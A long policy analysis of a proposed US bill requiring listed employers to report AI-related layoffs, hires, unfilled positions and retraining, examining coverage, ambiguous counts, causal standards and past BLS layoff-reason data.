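If "publicly traded" has its ordinary meaning, somewhat more than 5,000 companies would have to report at first. SIFMA counted 5,541 listed companies in the third quarter of 2026. Ritter's *The Number of Operating Companies Listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE* lists 3,657 domestic and 1,515 foreign companies at the end of 2025, a total of 5,172 that excludes investment funds and real estate trusts. The number of filings would be much higher if every subsidiary had to submit its own.

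No official statistic gives the share of American workers these companies employ, but it can be roughly estimated. Schlingemann and Stulz (2020), in *Have Exchange-Listed Firms Become Less Important for the Economy?*, put the employees of listed firms at 29.0% of private non-farm workers in 2019. That figure is too high for this purpose because it includes workers abroad, as companies often publish only their worldwide headcount. In *Privately Owned Companies Are the Lifeblood of the US Economy*, a note based on government data, the investment firm Apollo reports that US multinationals employ 44 million people worldwide, about 30 million of them in the United States. Reducing the listed firms' total by the same proportion gives a low estimate, since many listed firms have no foreign staff to subtract.

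Subtracting federal, state and local government jobs from the total number of jobs leaves about 131 million in the private sector. The figures for all jobs and for federal jobs come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2023 QCEW Coverage*, a count based on employers' unemployment-insurance filings.

| Millions of jobs, 2023 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 37.9 | 25.8 |
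| Federal government | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Total covered at the start | 40.8 | 28.8 |
| Share of all 153.1 million jobs | 27% | 19% |

The bill would probably at first cover between a fifth and a quarter of US jobs. The share would be a little higher if the 29% figure leaves out the American staff of foreign companies, as studies of listed firms often do. It would be slightly lower because federal employment has fallen since 2023. If a court read the borrowed definition literally, coverage would fall further, by the number of people listed parent companies employ directly.

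Public companies' share of employment has been more stable than their number. Ritter's count of domestic listed companies fell by more than half between 1997 and 2013 and has changed little since. Yet public companies' employment held steady from 1996 to 2022 because the remaining companies were larger, according to Roe and Wang's *Half the Firms, Double the Profits* (2024). The share has fallen since 1973, when listed firms employed over 41% of private non-farm workers. Schlingemann and Stulz attribute this decline mainly to the shift from manufacturing to services, where fewer companies list their shares.

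A sample of a fifth of all jobs would be enormous for a survey, but it would not be representative. In 2019, listed firms accounted for 79.6% of manufacturing workers and only 3.6% of those in education and health services. Factories abroad inflate the first figure, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. BLS could not multiply the reported layoffs by four or five to get a national total, because AI may affect a car factory and a private college quite differently. Large law and accounting firms are mostly partnerships without listed shares, so the first reports would also contain very little about junior lawyers and auditors, whose work with documents is among the easiest to hand to AI.

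## What employers would have to count

The Clarity Act would require employers to report four counts each quarter: people laid off, people hired, positions left unfilled and people being retrained, in each case only where the reason is substantially AI. The Senate text requires them to disclose "any" AI-related job impact, "including" these four, so an employer that cut pay because of AI might have to disclose that too. But the bill never defines an AI-related job impact, and most employers would probably report only the four numbers.

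Under the bill's wording, employers would report totals for each quarter. A bank that laid off 100 people because of AI every quarter would report 100 each time. Jackson Lewis paraphrases the layoff count as a number that "has substantially increased due to" AI, which would be a different measure. By that measure, the bank would have nothing to report after the first quarter, because the number had stopped rising.

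### The four counts

The layoff count covers people who lost their jobs during the quarter because AI took over their work. The bill doesn't define a layoff, and existing definitions differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* includes any suspension from pay of more than seven days. The federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* counts a temporary layoff only if it exceeds six months. An employer that sent 50 clerks home for two months while it tested an AI system would report 50 layoffs under the first definition and none under the second. Both definitions leave out people who leave voluntarily, so a company that paid 200 employees to resign might report no layoffs.

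The bill defines AI-related hires more loosely. They include anyone hired during the quarter because of "the incorporation of artificial intelligence", but the bill does not specify what the AI must be incorporated into. An AI engineer at a bank clearly counts. An electrician might count too, if a power company hired her because data centers need more electricity. Replacements would also count. If 15 members of a 60-person AI team quit and the company hires 15 more, it would probably report 15 AI-related hires, although the team is no larger.

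An employer would count a position as unfilled if somebody held it at any point in "the prior quarter" and the employer has decided not to fill it because AI does the work. JOLTS is little help here because it counts a vacancy only while the employer is actively recruiting.

The bill could also count a post twice or not at all, depending on what "prior quarter" means. In a report on April to June, it most naturally means January to March. Suppose a clerk retires in May and her employer decides in June not to replace her. Her post counts in that report because she held it between January and March. It counts again in the report on July to September, because she held it in April and May and the bill doesn't require the decision to be new. If "prior quarter" instead means the quarter that has just ended, her post counts only once. But if her employer waited until August to abolish the post,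 it would never count. On either reading, a company could keep posts out of the figures by freezing hiring for six months before it made a decision.

The retraining count covers people whom the employer "is retraining, or assisting in retraining" because of AI, whether or not they are its employees. An insurer that pays for former clerks to attend a community college would count them, and a software company with a free online AI course could arguably count everyone who takes it, even if that is a million people. The bill sets no minimum length for retraining, so a one-hour lesson on chatbots might count the same as a nine-month course.

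The number of workers retrained would probably be the largest of the four. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes a survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Just over a third of the service firms that used AI had retrained workers because of it, while only 4% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. Most of the training aimed to help people do their current jobs better, and some of it was informal show-and-tell.

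The Secretary of Labor could also demand "any other information" about AI-related job impacts, which could fill many of the gaps in the four counts. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* suggests that this power could support research comparing firms' use of AI with their employment.

Finally, each disclosure must include the "corresponding" NAICS codes. The bill doesn't specify how detailed the codes must be, or whether they describe the company or the workplace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* explains that JOLTS surveys workplaces and sorts them by industry. An insurer's call center could plausibly go under insurance or under telephone call centers, and if insurers chose inconsistently, the totals for both industries would be hard to interpret.

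### One quarter at an insurer

Insurers are a realistic test case because several are already shrinking parts of their workforce as they automate. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Travelers has cut its claims call-center staff by a third and is merging four call centers into two. Chubb plans to reduce its global workforce "significantly", relying heavily on normal turnover, while hiring more people in some areas and retraining others. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) put the planned cuts at about 8,600 of Chubb's 43,000 employees. Chubb would presumably report many of the U.S. cuts as unfilled positions and far fewer as layoffs.

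Ashbrook is an invented insurer with listed shares and 12,000 American employees. Between April and June it introduces a voice agent that takes customers' first reports of a claim, and software that reads repair bills. It lays off 120 call-center workers in May. Another 70 claims clerks quit or retire during the quarter, and Ashbrook decides not to replace them. It hires 45 people to build the systems and check their output. It also puts 300 claims staff on a course, running from May to August, about the disputed claims that the software can't settle. Assume that AI is plainly the reason for all of this. Ashbrook's report, due by July 30, would look like this:

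| Count | Number | Who or what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| People laid off | 120 | Call-center workers |
| People hired | 45 | AI engineers and reviewers |
| Positions left unfilled | 190 | 70 clerks' posts and 120 call-center posts |
| People in retraining | 300 | Claims staff on the course |

The figure of 190 follows from the bill's text. The call-center workers held their positions in the winter, and Ashbrook has decided not to fill those positions because AI does the work. Nothing in the bill excludes positions that an employer emptied through layoffs. Another insurer in the same situation might assume that Congress meant only resignations and retirements, and report 70. BLS could not tell from the form which approach a company had taken, so an insurer that reported 120 layoffs and 190 unfilled positions might have cut either 190 jobs or 310.

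### Two answers for the net effect

The bill gives no formula for the "net impact" that the Labor Department would have to analyze every second quarter. For Ashbrook, at least two are defensible:

- **People:** 45 hired − 120 laid off = −75
- **Jobs:** 45 hired − 120 laid off − 70 leavers not replaced = −145

Counting people shows how many AI put into or out of work at Ashbrook, and it excludes the clerks because they left by choice. Counting jobs shows how much smaller AI has made the company, which matters to anyone who would have applied for a clerk's post. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also measures the two separately. JOLTS counts people as they join and leave employers, while another program tracks the number of jobs at each workplace. That program calculates net change as jobs gained minus jobs lost, according to BLS's *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*.

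The choice of formula can even determine whether the result is positive or negative. If Ashbrook had hired 150 people instead of 45, the calculation for people would give +30 and the one for jobs −40. Two senators could then cite the same form, one to say that AI had added workers at Ashbrook and the other to say that it had destroyed jobs there. The calculation for jobs is the better headline figure because a company that shrinks through turnover, as Chubb plans to, could lose thousands of jobs with almost no change in the calculation for people.

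Adding up the figures on the form gives 45 − 120 − 190 = −265, which is wrong because it counts the call-center posts twice. Subtracting the overlap is complicated because layoffs are counted in people and unfilled posts in positions. If 40 of the 120 call-center workers had shared posts in pairs, Ashbrook would have laid off 120 people from 100 positions.

The net figure would also overstate job losses at companies that retrain staff for new work. Suppose 50 of the trainees move into new fraud-investigation posts and Ashbrook abolishes their old ones. It would report 50 more unfilled positions but no hires, because the trainees already worked there. The calculation would show 50 jobs lost, although nobody had left. The bill counts positions that disappear, but not positions that an employer creates and fills from within.

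If Ashbrook makes no further changes between July and September, it will report the same 300 people in retraining again, because the course runs until August. The Labor Department must summarize the calendar year in its fourth-quarter report. If it added up the quarters, it would count 600 people. On the more natural reading of "prior quarter", Ashbrook would also report the same 190 positions twice, because people held all of them at some point between April and June. The sum for the year would then be 45 − 120 − 380 = −455, more than three times the true loss of 145 jobs.

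Clear instructions could prevent most of these errors. BLS could ask employers how many people began retraining during the quarter, and how many unfilled positions they also reported as layoffs or transfers. It would have less freedom to exclude those overlapping positions from the count, because the law would require that count.

### What the counts leave out

Shorter hours do not fit any of the four counts. If Ashbrook had kept its 120 call-center workers but cut their week from 40 hours to 15, it would have eliminated the equivalent of 75 full-time jobs and reported no layoffs. Congress addressed this problem in the WARN Act, which treats a cut in hours of more than half as a loss of employment if it lasts six months. The four counts also omit lower pay. If AI made claims work simpler, an insurer might pay new staff $18 an hour instead of $26 without changing the number of jobs.

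Employers' reports would mostly omit changes in the work itself. At Travelers, AI summaries have cut the average time staff spend on some policy renewals by 30%, according to early results reported by Carrier Management. Kertai would prefer the government to measure such changes directly, through task completion times and error rates. These measures would reveal more about how people work, but they would be hard to add up across insurers, hospitals and factories. Faster renewals also don't by themselves show whether anyone's job is at risk.

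The bill would also miss most jobs that employers decide not to create because of AI. An insurer that bought a voice agent instead of opening a planned 200-person call center would report none of those jobs, since nobody had held them. In the New York Fed's survey, 15% of AI-using service firms said they had hired fewer workers than they would have without AI, and 13% said they had hired more. The Clarity Act's counts would include the extra hires, but would include forgone hires only when an employer left an existing position unfilled. The published net effect could therefore be positive in a region where AI had reduced employment. The survey gives shares of firms, not numbers of workers, so it can't show whether that is happening in New York.

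Layoffs are also hard to classify when the work moves to contractors. Suppose Ashbrook dismisses ten staff designers and pays two freelancers who use AI to do the same work. Ashbrook could say that either AI or the freelancers replaced the designers, and it would report the ten layoffs only if it said AI did. The freelancers would probably not count as hires in either case, because JOLTS relies on contractors' own employers to count them, and self-employed designers have no employer.

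AI can also destroy jobs at a company by helping its competitors. Chegg, a listed homework-help company, cut 388 jobs in October 2025, about 45% of its workforce. Reuters' *Chegg to lay off 45% of workforce as AI disruption hits business* (2025) reported that the company blamed AI and fewer visitors from Google. *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock* (Lutz, 2025) describes how students moved to free chatbots while search engines began answering their questions directly.

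The bill's layoff count includes only people whose functions AI replaced. A laid-off tutor might be counted, since a chatbot can do a tutor's work. An accountant whom Chegg laid off because AI had reduced its revenue would not be. Chegg might still have to disclose her layoff under the general duty to report any AI-related job impact, but another company could reasonably interpret that duty as not covering a layoff like hers.

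### Occupation, age and place

Ashbrook's form would not show that the 120 people laid off worked in a call center. The bill asks for industries but not occupations, although Warner wants to know which jobs AI is eliminating. A state with money to retrain insurance workers would know that the industry was losing jobs, but not whether to design courses for telephone staff or for underwriters. The sponsors seem to know that this matters. In their March 2026 letter about JOLTS, they also asked BLS to collect the occupations and wages of new hires and departing workers, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (2026), but their bill requires neither.

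The reports would also leave out workers' ages, so Congress could not tell from them whether the people losing jobs were mostly 23 or 58. Chicago Policy Review noted that Warner has asked how people will reach mid-career if AI removes entry-level jobs, and the strongest signs of an effect so far concern young workers. Subsidies for first jobs would suit the younger group, while the older group might need help until retirement. Congress would need other data to choose between them.

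The bill also doesn't require employers to report where the jobs were. Automation may have eliminated 400,000 US manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, according to research that Chicago Policy Review cites, and the losses especially strained the communities that depended on those jobs. A WARN notice concerns a single site, so officials know where to send help. Under the Clarity Act, Ashbrook would give one figure for the whole country, whether its call center was in Omaha or spread over six cities. Moylan wants better information about Guam, but he could not get a figure for it from the four counts because employers would combine the territories with the states. Under Warner's bill with Budd, the data that companies could voluntarily share do include the location of AI use, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*.

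The bill doesn't require employers to report their total workforce or total layoffs. Losing 120 people means losing 1% of the workforce at a company of 12,000 but 40% at a company of 300. BLS could get workforce size from the payroll records it already receives, but it couldn't calculate from them what share of a company's layoffs AI had caused.

The Secretary could require all of this as "other information". Occupation would be the most useful addition, because retraining programs depend on it and employers already know their workers' job titles. Asking for everything at once would be harder to justify. If Ashbrook broke down its 120 layoffs by occupation, age group and county, some entries would cover only one or two people, and their former colleagues could easily identify them.

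## When a job change is "substantially due to" AI

Ashbrook's form was easy to fill in because AI was plainly the reason for everything on it. Most employers change their workforce for several reasons at once, and under the Clarity Act they would have to decide which changes were "substantially due to" AI. The sponsors' second premise is that employers can tell. To do so, an employer would need to know which of its software counts as AI and how large a part AI must have played in a change.

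### Which software counts as AI

The bill takes its definition of AI from a law enacted in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022) contains the definition, which covers a "machine-based system" that works toward objectives set by people and can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The system takes in information about its surroundings, builds a model from it by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

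A lot of ordinary software counts as AI under this definition, including a bank's fraud filter that learns from past transactions to flag suspicious payments and a supermarket's program that learns from past sales how much bread to order. A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages is not AI, because it doesn't build a model. A self-checkout machine that only reads barcodes and adds up prices isn't AI either, although the software in a camera trained to spot unscanned items probably is.

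The European Union has a similar definition and has tried to specify more precisely what it covers. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify spam filters, fraud detection and expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by specialists) as AI, but not software that only carries out rules written by people. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the excluded tools include Excel formulas, database queries and linear regression, a standard statistical method.

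The Clarity Act lists no exclusions from its definition of AI. Banks have long used regression to score loan applications. The scoring formula comes from automated analysis of past loans and recommends whom to accept, so a bank that dismissed 30 loan officers because of it would seem to owe a report, even though the same formula might not count as AI in Europe. The White House budget office's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies to government purchases, uses a different definition that leaves out common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors and map navigation. Under the Clarity Act, a delivery company that cut its dispatchers because of an off-the-shelf navigation app would have to count those job cuts.

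The American definition also omits "content," which the European version lists among the things an AI system can produce. A company that replaced its copywriters with a text generator could argue that the generator makes no prediction, recommendation or decision. This argument is weak, since language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and a court would be unlikely to conclude that a law about AI leaves out chatbots. Congress could still settle the matter by adding "content" to the definition.

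One argument for a broad definition of AI is that a fraud analyst replaced by ten-year-old software needs a new job as much as one replaced by a chatbot. But many managers filling in the form would probably think only of chatbots, while more careful ones would include older software, so their numbers would not be comparable. Kertai, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants the government to set precise technical criteria for what qualifies as AI. BLS could get most of the benefit of such criteria by publishing a page of examples.

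### One layoff, four counts

Employers that agreed on what AI is could still disagree about whether it caused a layoff. There are at least four standards they might use, from the strictest to the loosest:

- **Sole cause:** AI was the only reason.
- **Necessary cause:** the person would have kept the job if not for AI. Lawyers call this "but-for" causation.
- **Substantial cause:** AI was an important reason, even if another reason mattered more.
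- **Contributing factor:** AI played some part, however small.

Suppose a travel company lays off 100 people in one quarter, from five teams.

| Team | What happened | Sole | Necessary | Substantial | Contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat support | AI took over the work and nothing else changed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Phone support | AI took some of the calls, and a lost client took more. The team would have survived either one alone | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
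| Data entry | AI took over the work just as the company closed the office. Either would have ended the jobs | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Sales | Bookings collapsed. AI saved the remaining staff a little time, but the company would have made the same cuts anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Drivers | The company sold its 10 buses and laid off their 10 drivers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **50** | **65** | **90** |

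The necessary-cause standard gives an odd result for the data-entry team. AI now does all of the team's work, but none of the layoffs count as caused by AI, because those people would have lost their jobs anyway when the office closed. By the same reasoning, the closure didn't cause the layoffs either. Courts have faced this problem in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. They developed the idea of a substantial cause partly to avoid concluding that neither fire was responsible.

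"Substantially due to" most naturally means a substantial cause, which makes the count 65. But the Supreme Court usually reads phrases such as "because of" in a statute as requiring a necessary cause. A judge might read "due to" the same way and treat "substantially" as an extra requirement, which would make the count 50. Early descriptions of the bill differ too. CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, described layoffs "largely due to AI", while the think tank ITIF (2025) wrote "primarily driven by AI". If "primarily" means that AI mattered more than everything else combined, the count is 20.

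States use other tests. California's new rule has the "substantial part" test, while New York asks employers whether automation "contributed" to a layoff, according to the National Law Review. The travel company could therefore truthfully tell New York that AI contributed to its sales layoffs but leave the same people out of its federal count.

### How trade law handled mixed causes

Congress has written a test for mixed causes of job loss before. It created Trade Adjustment Assistance to help workers who lost their jobs because of imports, and the Labor Department had to decide who qualified. The 1962 version of the law required imports to be a "major cause", which officials took to mean greater than all other causes combined. Few workers could meet that standard, so in 1974 Congress required only that imports had "contributed importantly". The U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* defines this as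 a cause that is important "but not necessarily more important than any other cause".

The 1974 law also uses the term "substantial cause", in a separate part about tariffs and quotas, and defines it as an important cause that is "not less than any other cause". The travel company would report 20 layoffs under "major cause", 65 under "contributed importantly" and 35 under "substantial cause", which excludes the phone-support team because the lost client mattered more than AI. An employer that used this federal definition of "substantial" would report about half as many layoffs as one that relied on the word's ordinary meaning, and both could defend their answer.

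The Labor Department applied the standard when unions sought trade assistance after Pittsburgh Plate Glass closed a sheet-glass plant in Mount Vernon, Ohio, in 1976. It surveyed the plant's customers to see which had bought less from the plant and more from abroad. Those customers accounted for 7.4% of the surveyed sales in 1974 and 3.9% in 1975. The department decided that imports had not contributed importantly, and blamed a recession and the spread of float glass, which was better and cheaper. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *United Glass and Ceramic Workers of North America v. Marshall* (1978).

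The law gave the department no numerical threshold. A Senate committee had said that a cause must be more than trivial, but doubted that anyone could realistically apply "a percentage of causation". The judges accepted that officials would have to develop a "feel" for the standard by deciding cases. Decades later, the department was still using customer surveys. In a case before the U.S. Court of International Trade (2003), it had written to six customers that had reduced their orders from a paper company, and five had replied.

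So a vague causal test can produce usable decisions. But in the trade program, one department judged every case, and it could check a company's account by surveying customers about what they had bought. Under the Clarity Act, more than 5,000 listed companies would each interpret "substantially due to" for themselves. They would also mostly be judging their own motives, which can't be checked with anything like a customer survey.

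### Hard cases

Salesforce, a business software company, is one of the clearest cases. In 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the customer-support workforce from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period, with similar satisfaction scores. If people would otherwise have handled the AI agents' conversations, the cuts would meet any of the four causal tests. It is less clear which reporting category applies, because some of the 4,000 were probably unfilled positions rather than layoffs. A spokesperson quoted in TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* said the company no longer needed to "actively backfill" support roles.

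Meta's reasons are much harder to fit into the bill. In April 2026 the company told staff that it would lay off about 8,000 people, partly to "offset the other investments we're making", according to Fox Business' *Meta informs staff of layoffs affecting 8,000 employees amid AI push*. Most of that investment is in AI data centers and computing. The layoff count would leave out a worker dismissed to help pay for a data center, as it would the accountant at Chegg, because AI has not taken over her functions. She would be left out even if she would have kept her job without the spending, and so in one sense lost it because of AI.

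In a later memo, Meta gave a different reason: managers had used "AI native design principles" to plan their departments, and many could now work with smaller teams, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* (2026). That sounds more like replacement. The article also cites an estimate from Evercore analysts that the layoffs would save about $3 billion, around 2% of the $125–145 billion Meta planned to invest in 2026. This makes it doubtful that the company needed the cuts to pay for its data centers. Meta could report none of its American layoffs or nearly all of them, depending on which memo the person filling in the form relied on.

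Some companies cut staff before AI can do the work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune (2026) that headlines blame AI for layoffs when the companies' own statements begin "We expect that". Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that his company was "adjusting early" as it cut about 14% of its workforce, though he also said AI was already automating many of its workflows. Jack Dorsey justified laying off more than 4,000 people at the payments company Block by pointing to what a smaller team could do with "the tools we're building". Both executives' statements appear in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (Chapman, 2026).

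A strict reading of the bill would exclude a layoff made only because the employer expects AI to replace the work, since AI has not yet replaced anything. A looser reading would include it because the employer acted on a forecast that AI would do so. If the forecast turned out to be wrong and the company rehired 50 of the people it had laid off, those 50 would probably not count as AI-related hires. The published figures would then still show those 50 jobs as lost, and the bill has no procedure for correcting earlier reports.

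Gradual productivity gains also make it hard to count the layoffs due to AI. Suppose 100 people process invoices, and AI makes each of them 15% faster. The company now needs only 87 people for the same work (100 / 1.15), but it keeps everyone for six months and then cuts 20 jobs when it merges two departments. It could reasonably attribute 13 of the layoffs to AI, though it couldn't identify which 13. It could also report none, because AI has not taken over any one person's job, or all 20, because the merger would have been impractical without AI.

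If the number of invoices had meanwhile grown by 10%, the company would need 110 people without AI and 96 with it. It might then lay off four people, even though AI had reduced its need for staff by 14.

Companies tend to describe such reorganizations in ways that don't separate the causes. Chapman reported that Barclays attributed 5,000 job cuts to "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI". That description could justify counting all 5,000 cuts as due to AI, or only some unknown fraction of them. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon made large cuts while investing heavily in AI and said it was reducing bureaucracy. That may well be true, but AI can also make it easier to remove a layer of managers, for example by writing the reports they used to compile.

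A company that moves work to an outside vendor may not have the information to tell whether the resulting job losses were substantially due to AI. Suppose a manufacturer's payroll department costs $3 million a year, and the manufacturer lays off the department after a vendor that uses AI offers to do the work for $2 million. If the vendor would have charged $2.5 million without AI, the manufacturer would probably have accepted anyway, so AI was not a necessary cause, but it was if the vendor would have charged $3.5 million. Only the vendor knows roughly what it would have charged, and it has good commercial reasons not to tell customers how much AI has lowered its costs.

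### How strong is the objection?

Kertai accepts that the connection is clear when a company replaces support agents with chatbots. He argues that in the "vast majority" of situations, AI is part of a broader workflow and helps people with their tasks, so it is "nearly impossible" to determine which job losses it caused. His examples are tools that schedule meetings, draft routine reports and summarize discussions, freeing people for other work.

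These examples support less than he claims. If a tool frees an hour a day and nobody loses a job, the employer can confidently report zero layoffs. More than 95% of AI-using firms told the Census Bureau that their total employment had not changed, so most uses of AI would probably never require an employer to decide whether AI caused a layoff. That decision becomes difficult when a company has used such tools for a while and then shrinks. The statements from Meta, Coinbase and Barclays suggest that this is common among large job cuts, and Kertai's objection is strong in those cases.

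GovAI was more cautious in its June 2026 brief and left open whether attribution could be reliable. It described the bills it examined as first steps that Congress should follow with better measurement. It also warned that policymakers could misallocate money by overreacting to fears of job loss, or leave workers without support by preparing too little. The causal standard affects both risks, because Congress might spend too much on retraining if the travel company reported 90 AI layoffs and too little if it reported 20.

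The best reply to the objection is that the government could choose a standard and explain it. BLS might tell employers to count a layoff only if AI now does most of the person's former work and the job would otherwise still exist. For some kinds of work, it could also name the evidence to use, such as the share of customer conversations that AI handles. A trade program that helps companies hurt by imports offers a precedent. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, its officials can accept certificates in which a company's customers state that they have bought more imports.

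BLS could also let employers answer "cannot tell". If the travel company counted its 20 chat-support workers, excluded its 10 drivers and could not tell about the other 70, BLS could publish a range of 20 to 90. A range that wide would be little help in planning a retraining program, but it would be more accurate than a single number that depended on one manager's reading of "substantially". It would also show Congress how much of the total was uncertain.

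A definition in the bill itself would be safer than guidance, because since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts give agencies less freedom to interpret vague laws than the department had in the glass case. But even a precise definition wouldn't help the invoice company work out what it would have done without AI. And people may attribute too much to AI because it is on their minds. Anders Humlum, one of the economists behind the Danish study, told the Chicago Policy Review that for this reason he wouldn't want employers' reports to be the only measure of job losses. He still thought they could serve as an "initial flag", since they would arrive sooner than a careful study.

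The second premise is therefore only partly true. Employers can confidently identify some AI layoffs, mostly those where a system has taken over a whole, well-defined job. For other layoffs, the bill as written would collect reports based on thousands of different interpretations of "substantially due to."

### Why accurate reports would not add up to AI's effect on employment

Even if every employer attributed its own job changes perfectly, the total would not equal AI's effect on employment, because much of that effect occurs at other companies, such as the translation agency's competitors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that AI can also lead to new companies.

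Consider a phone company that replaces 100 support workers with AI and lowers its prices:

- It gains customers and hires 40 installers to connect them.
- A rival loses those customers and lays off 70 people.
- Households spend what they save on their phone bills elsewhere, which creates 60 jobs in restaurants and shops.
- A new company that tests phone agents hires 30 people.

AI has eliminated a net 40 jobs (−100 + 40 − 70 + 60 + 30). The phone company would report 100 layoffs, and perhaps the 40 hires. The rival would leave its 70 people out of its layoff count, because they lost their jobs to competition. No restaurant would know that a chatbot was the reason it hired extra waiters. If households' savings had created 120 jobs instead of 60, AI would have added a net 20 jobs, but the phone company's report would have been the same.

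Pinterest may be a case like Chegg. It said in January 2026 that it would cut just under 15% of its workforce as it moved resources into AI. A commentator at Prof G Media argued that the cuts were really because Meta and TikTok were using AI better and winning Pinterest's advertisers, but Pinterest's own explanation may be right. The glass workers' unions similarly argued in the 1970s that imports had driven other American glassmakers to compete harder for the Ohio plant's customers. The D.C. Circuit accepted that such effects could be real but thought they would be extremely hard to trace in that case.

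A deeper problem with adding up employers' answers is that each employer considers only its own use of AI, while AI's effect on national employment depends on a comparison with an economy in which no company had AI. No single employer can make that comparison. To decide whether AI was a necessary cause, the phone company has to imagine what it would have done without its own AI while its competitors still had theirs. It might have lost so many customers to them that it laid off 120 people instead of 100, in which case it could truthfully say that adopting AI had saved 20 jobs. Kertai similarly notes that companies that fail to adopt new technology may also cut jobs.

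AI's indirect effects on employment can be larger than its direct ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) describes evidence that early forms of AI shifted employment away from the jobs whose tasks AI could do more of. But firms also grew, which raised total employment, including in those same jobs. A count of replaced workers would have wrongly suggested that employment fell. The balance may be different now, because today's AI can do far more.

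The Office of Senator Mark Warner promised "a clear picture of AI's impact on the workforce". Even if employers correctly identified every job change due to AI, the reports would cover only people whose own employer had replaced them with AI. That would still be useful to a state deciding whom to retrain, because a laid-off support worker needs help whether or not AI has created a job for an installer elsewhere.

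## Whether employers report the causes of job cuts accurately

The sponsors' third premise is that employers will report AI's effect on their jobs accurately if the law requires them to. Nobody can test this directly until such a law exists, but American employers have explained their job cuts in government interviews, on a state form and in public announcements. They blamed technology for about 0.1% of the job losses in the interviews, none on the form and 21% in the announcements of 2026. The records cover different years and different kinds of cuts, which explains some of the differences, and much of the rest probably depends on who was asking.

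### The layoff interviews

From 1995 to 2013, BLS ran the Mass Layoff Statistics program with the states. When at least 50 people filed new unemployment claims against the same employer within five weeks, a state analyst phoned the employer. The analyst asked whether the layoff had lasted more than 30 days, how many people had lost their jobs and why. Because the workers' claims revealed the layoff, an employer couldn't avoid being counted by staying silent.

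*Mass layoff data indicate outsourcing and offshoring work*, a 2005 article by BLS officials Brown and Siegel, reports that the interviews were voluntary and that 95% of employers responded in 2004. Employers did not see the questions or the possible answers in advance. They explained the layoff in their own words, and the analyst chose the closest match from a list of about 25 reasons, which included automation.

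Analysts rarely chose it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013) gives figures for the program's last three full years:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs due to automation or technological advances | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Separations in those layoffs | 1,002 | 1,104 | 1,613 |
| Separations where the employer did not know the reason | 175,502 | 122,483 | 131,175 |
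| Separations where the employer refused to answer | 80,333 | 63,382 | 67,080 |
| All separations in the program | 1,257,134 | 1,112,710 | 1,257,212 |

Automation accounted for only 0.13% of separations in 2012, the highest share of the three years. BLS withheld the 2004 figure under its disclosure rules, which usually means the number was small enough to identify an employer.

The interviews' count of jobs lost to automation seems too low. Automation eliminated an estimated 400,000 manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, or about 24,000 a year. That estimate covers an earlier period and includes jobs that disappeared without a mass layoff, so the two figures shouldn't match, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the interviews missed most of automation's effect.

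One cause was probably the coding, because the published table puts each layoff under a single reason, even though analysts could record a secondary one. If a factory installed robots to save money and dismissed 80 people, the analyst could reasonably have chosen cost control, which accounted for 32,017 separations in 2012, or restructuring, which accounted for 44,088.

Missing answers mattered even more. Employers gave no reason for 16% of separations in 2012, mostly because they did not know it. If automation had caused one in 50 of those separations, the number attributed to it would have more than tripled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that errors could come from employers' "inability or unwillingness" to provide correct information, and the table suggests that inability was more common.

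### What BLS learned by asking about offshoring

In the early 2000s, interest grew in how many jobs American companies were moving abroad. The layoff program already listed "overseas relocation" as a reason for layoffs, but analysts recorded it only when an employer happened to mention it. BLS also concluded that relocation wasn't really a reason, because a company that moves its call center to Mexico does so for some further reason, such as lower costs.

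From January 2004, analysts asked employers two extra questions about every layoff that was not seasonal or due to a vacation period. The first was whether the layoff included moving work to another of the company's own locations, and the second was whether it included moving work to a different company under contract. If the employer answered yes to either, analysts asked where the work had gone and how many of the layoffs resulted from the move.

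Brown and Siegel report that 366 of 3,222 such layoffs in the first year involved moving work. Employers linked 16,197 separations, about 2.5% of the non-seasonal total, to work that had left the country. In 200 of the 366 layoffs, the recorded reason was reorganization within the company, so the reason alone would not have shown that work had moved.

Employers could easily report AI-related job cuts under the same category. A company that merges two departments after buying an AI system can truthfully call the layoffs a restructuring. In this respect, the Clarity Act's direct question about AI is better than a list of 25 possible answers that includes AI.

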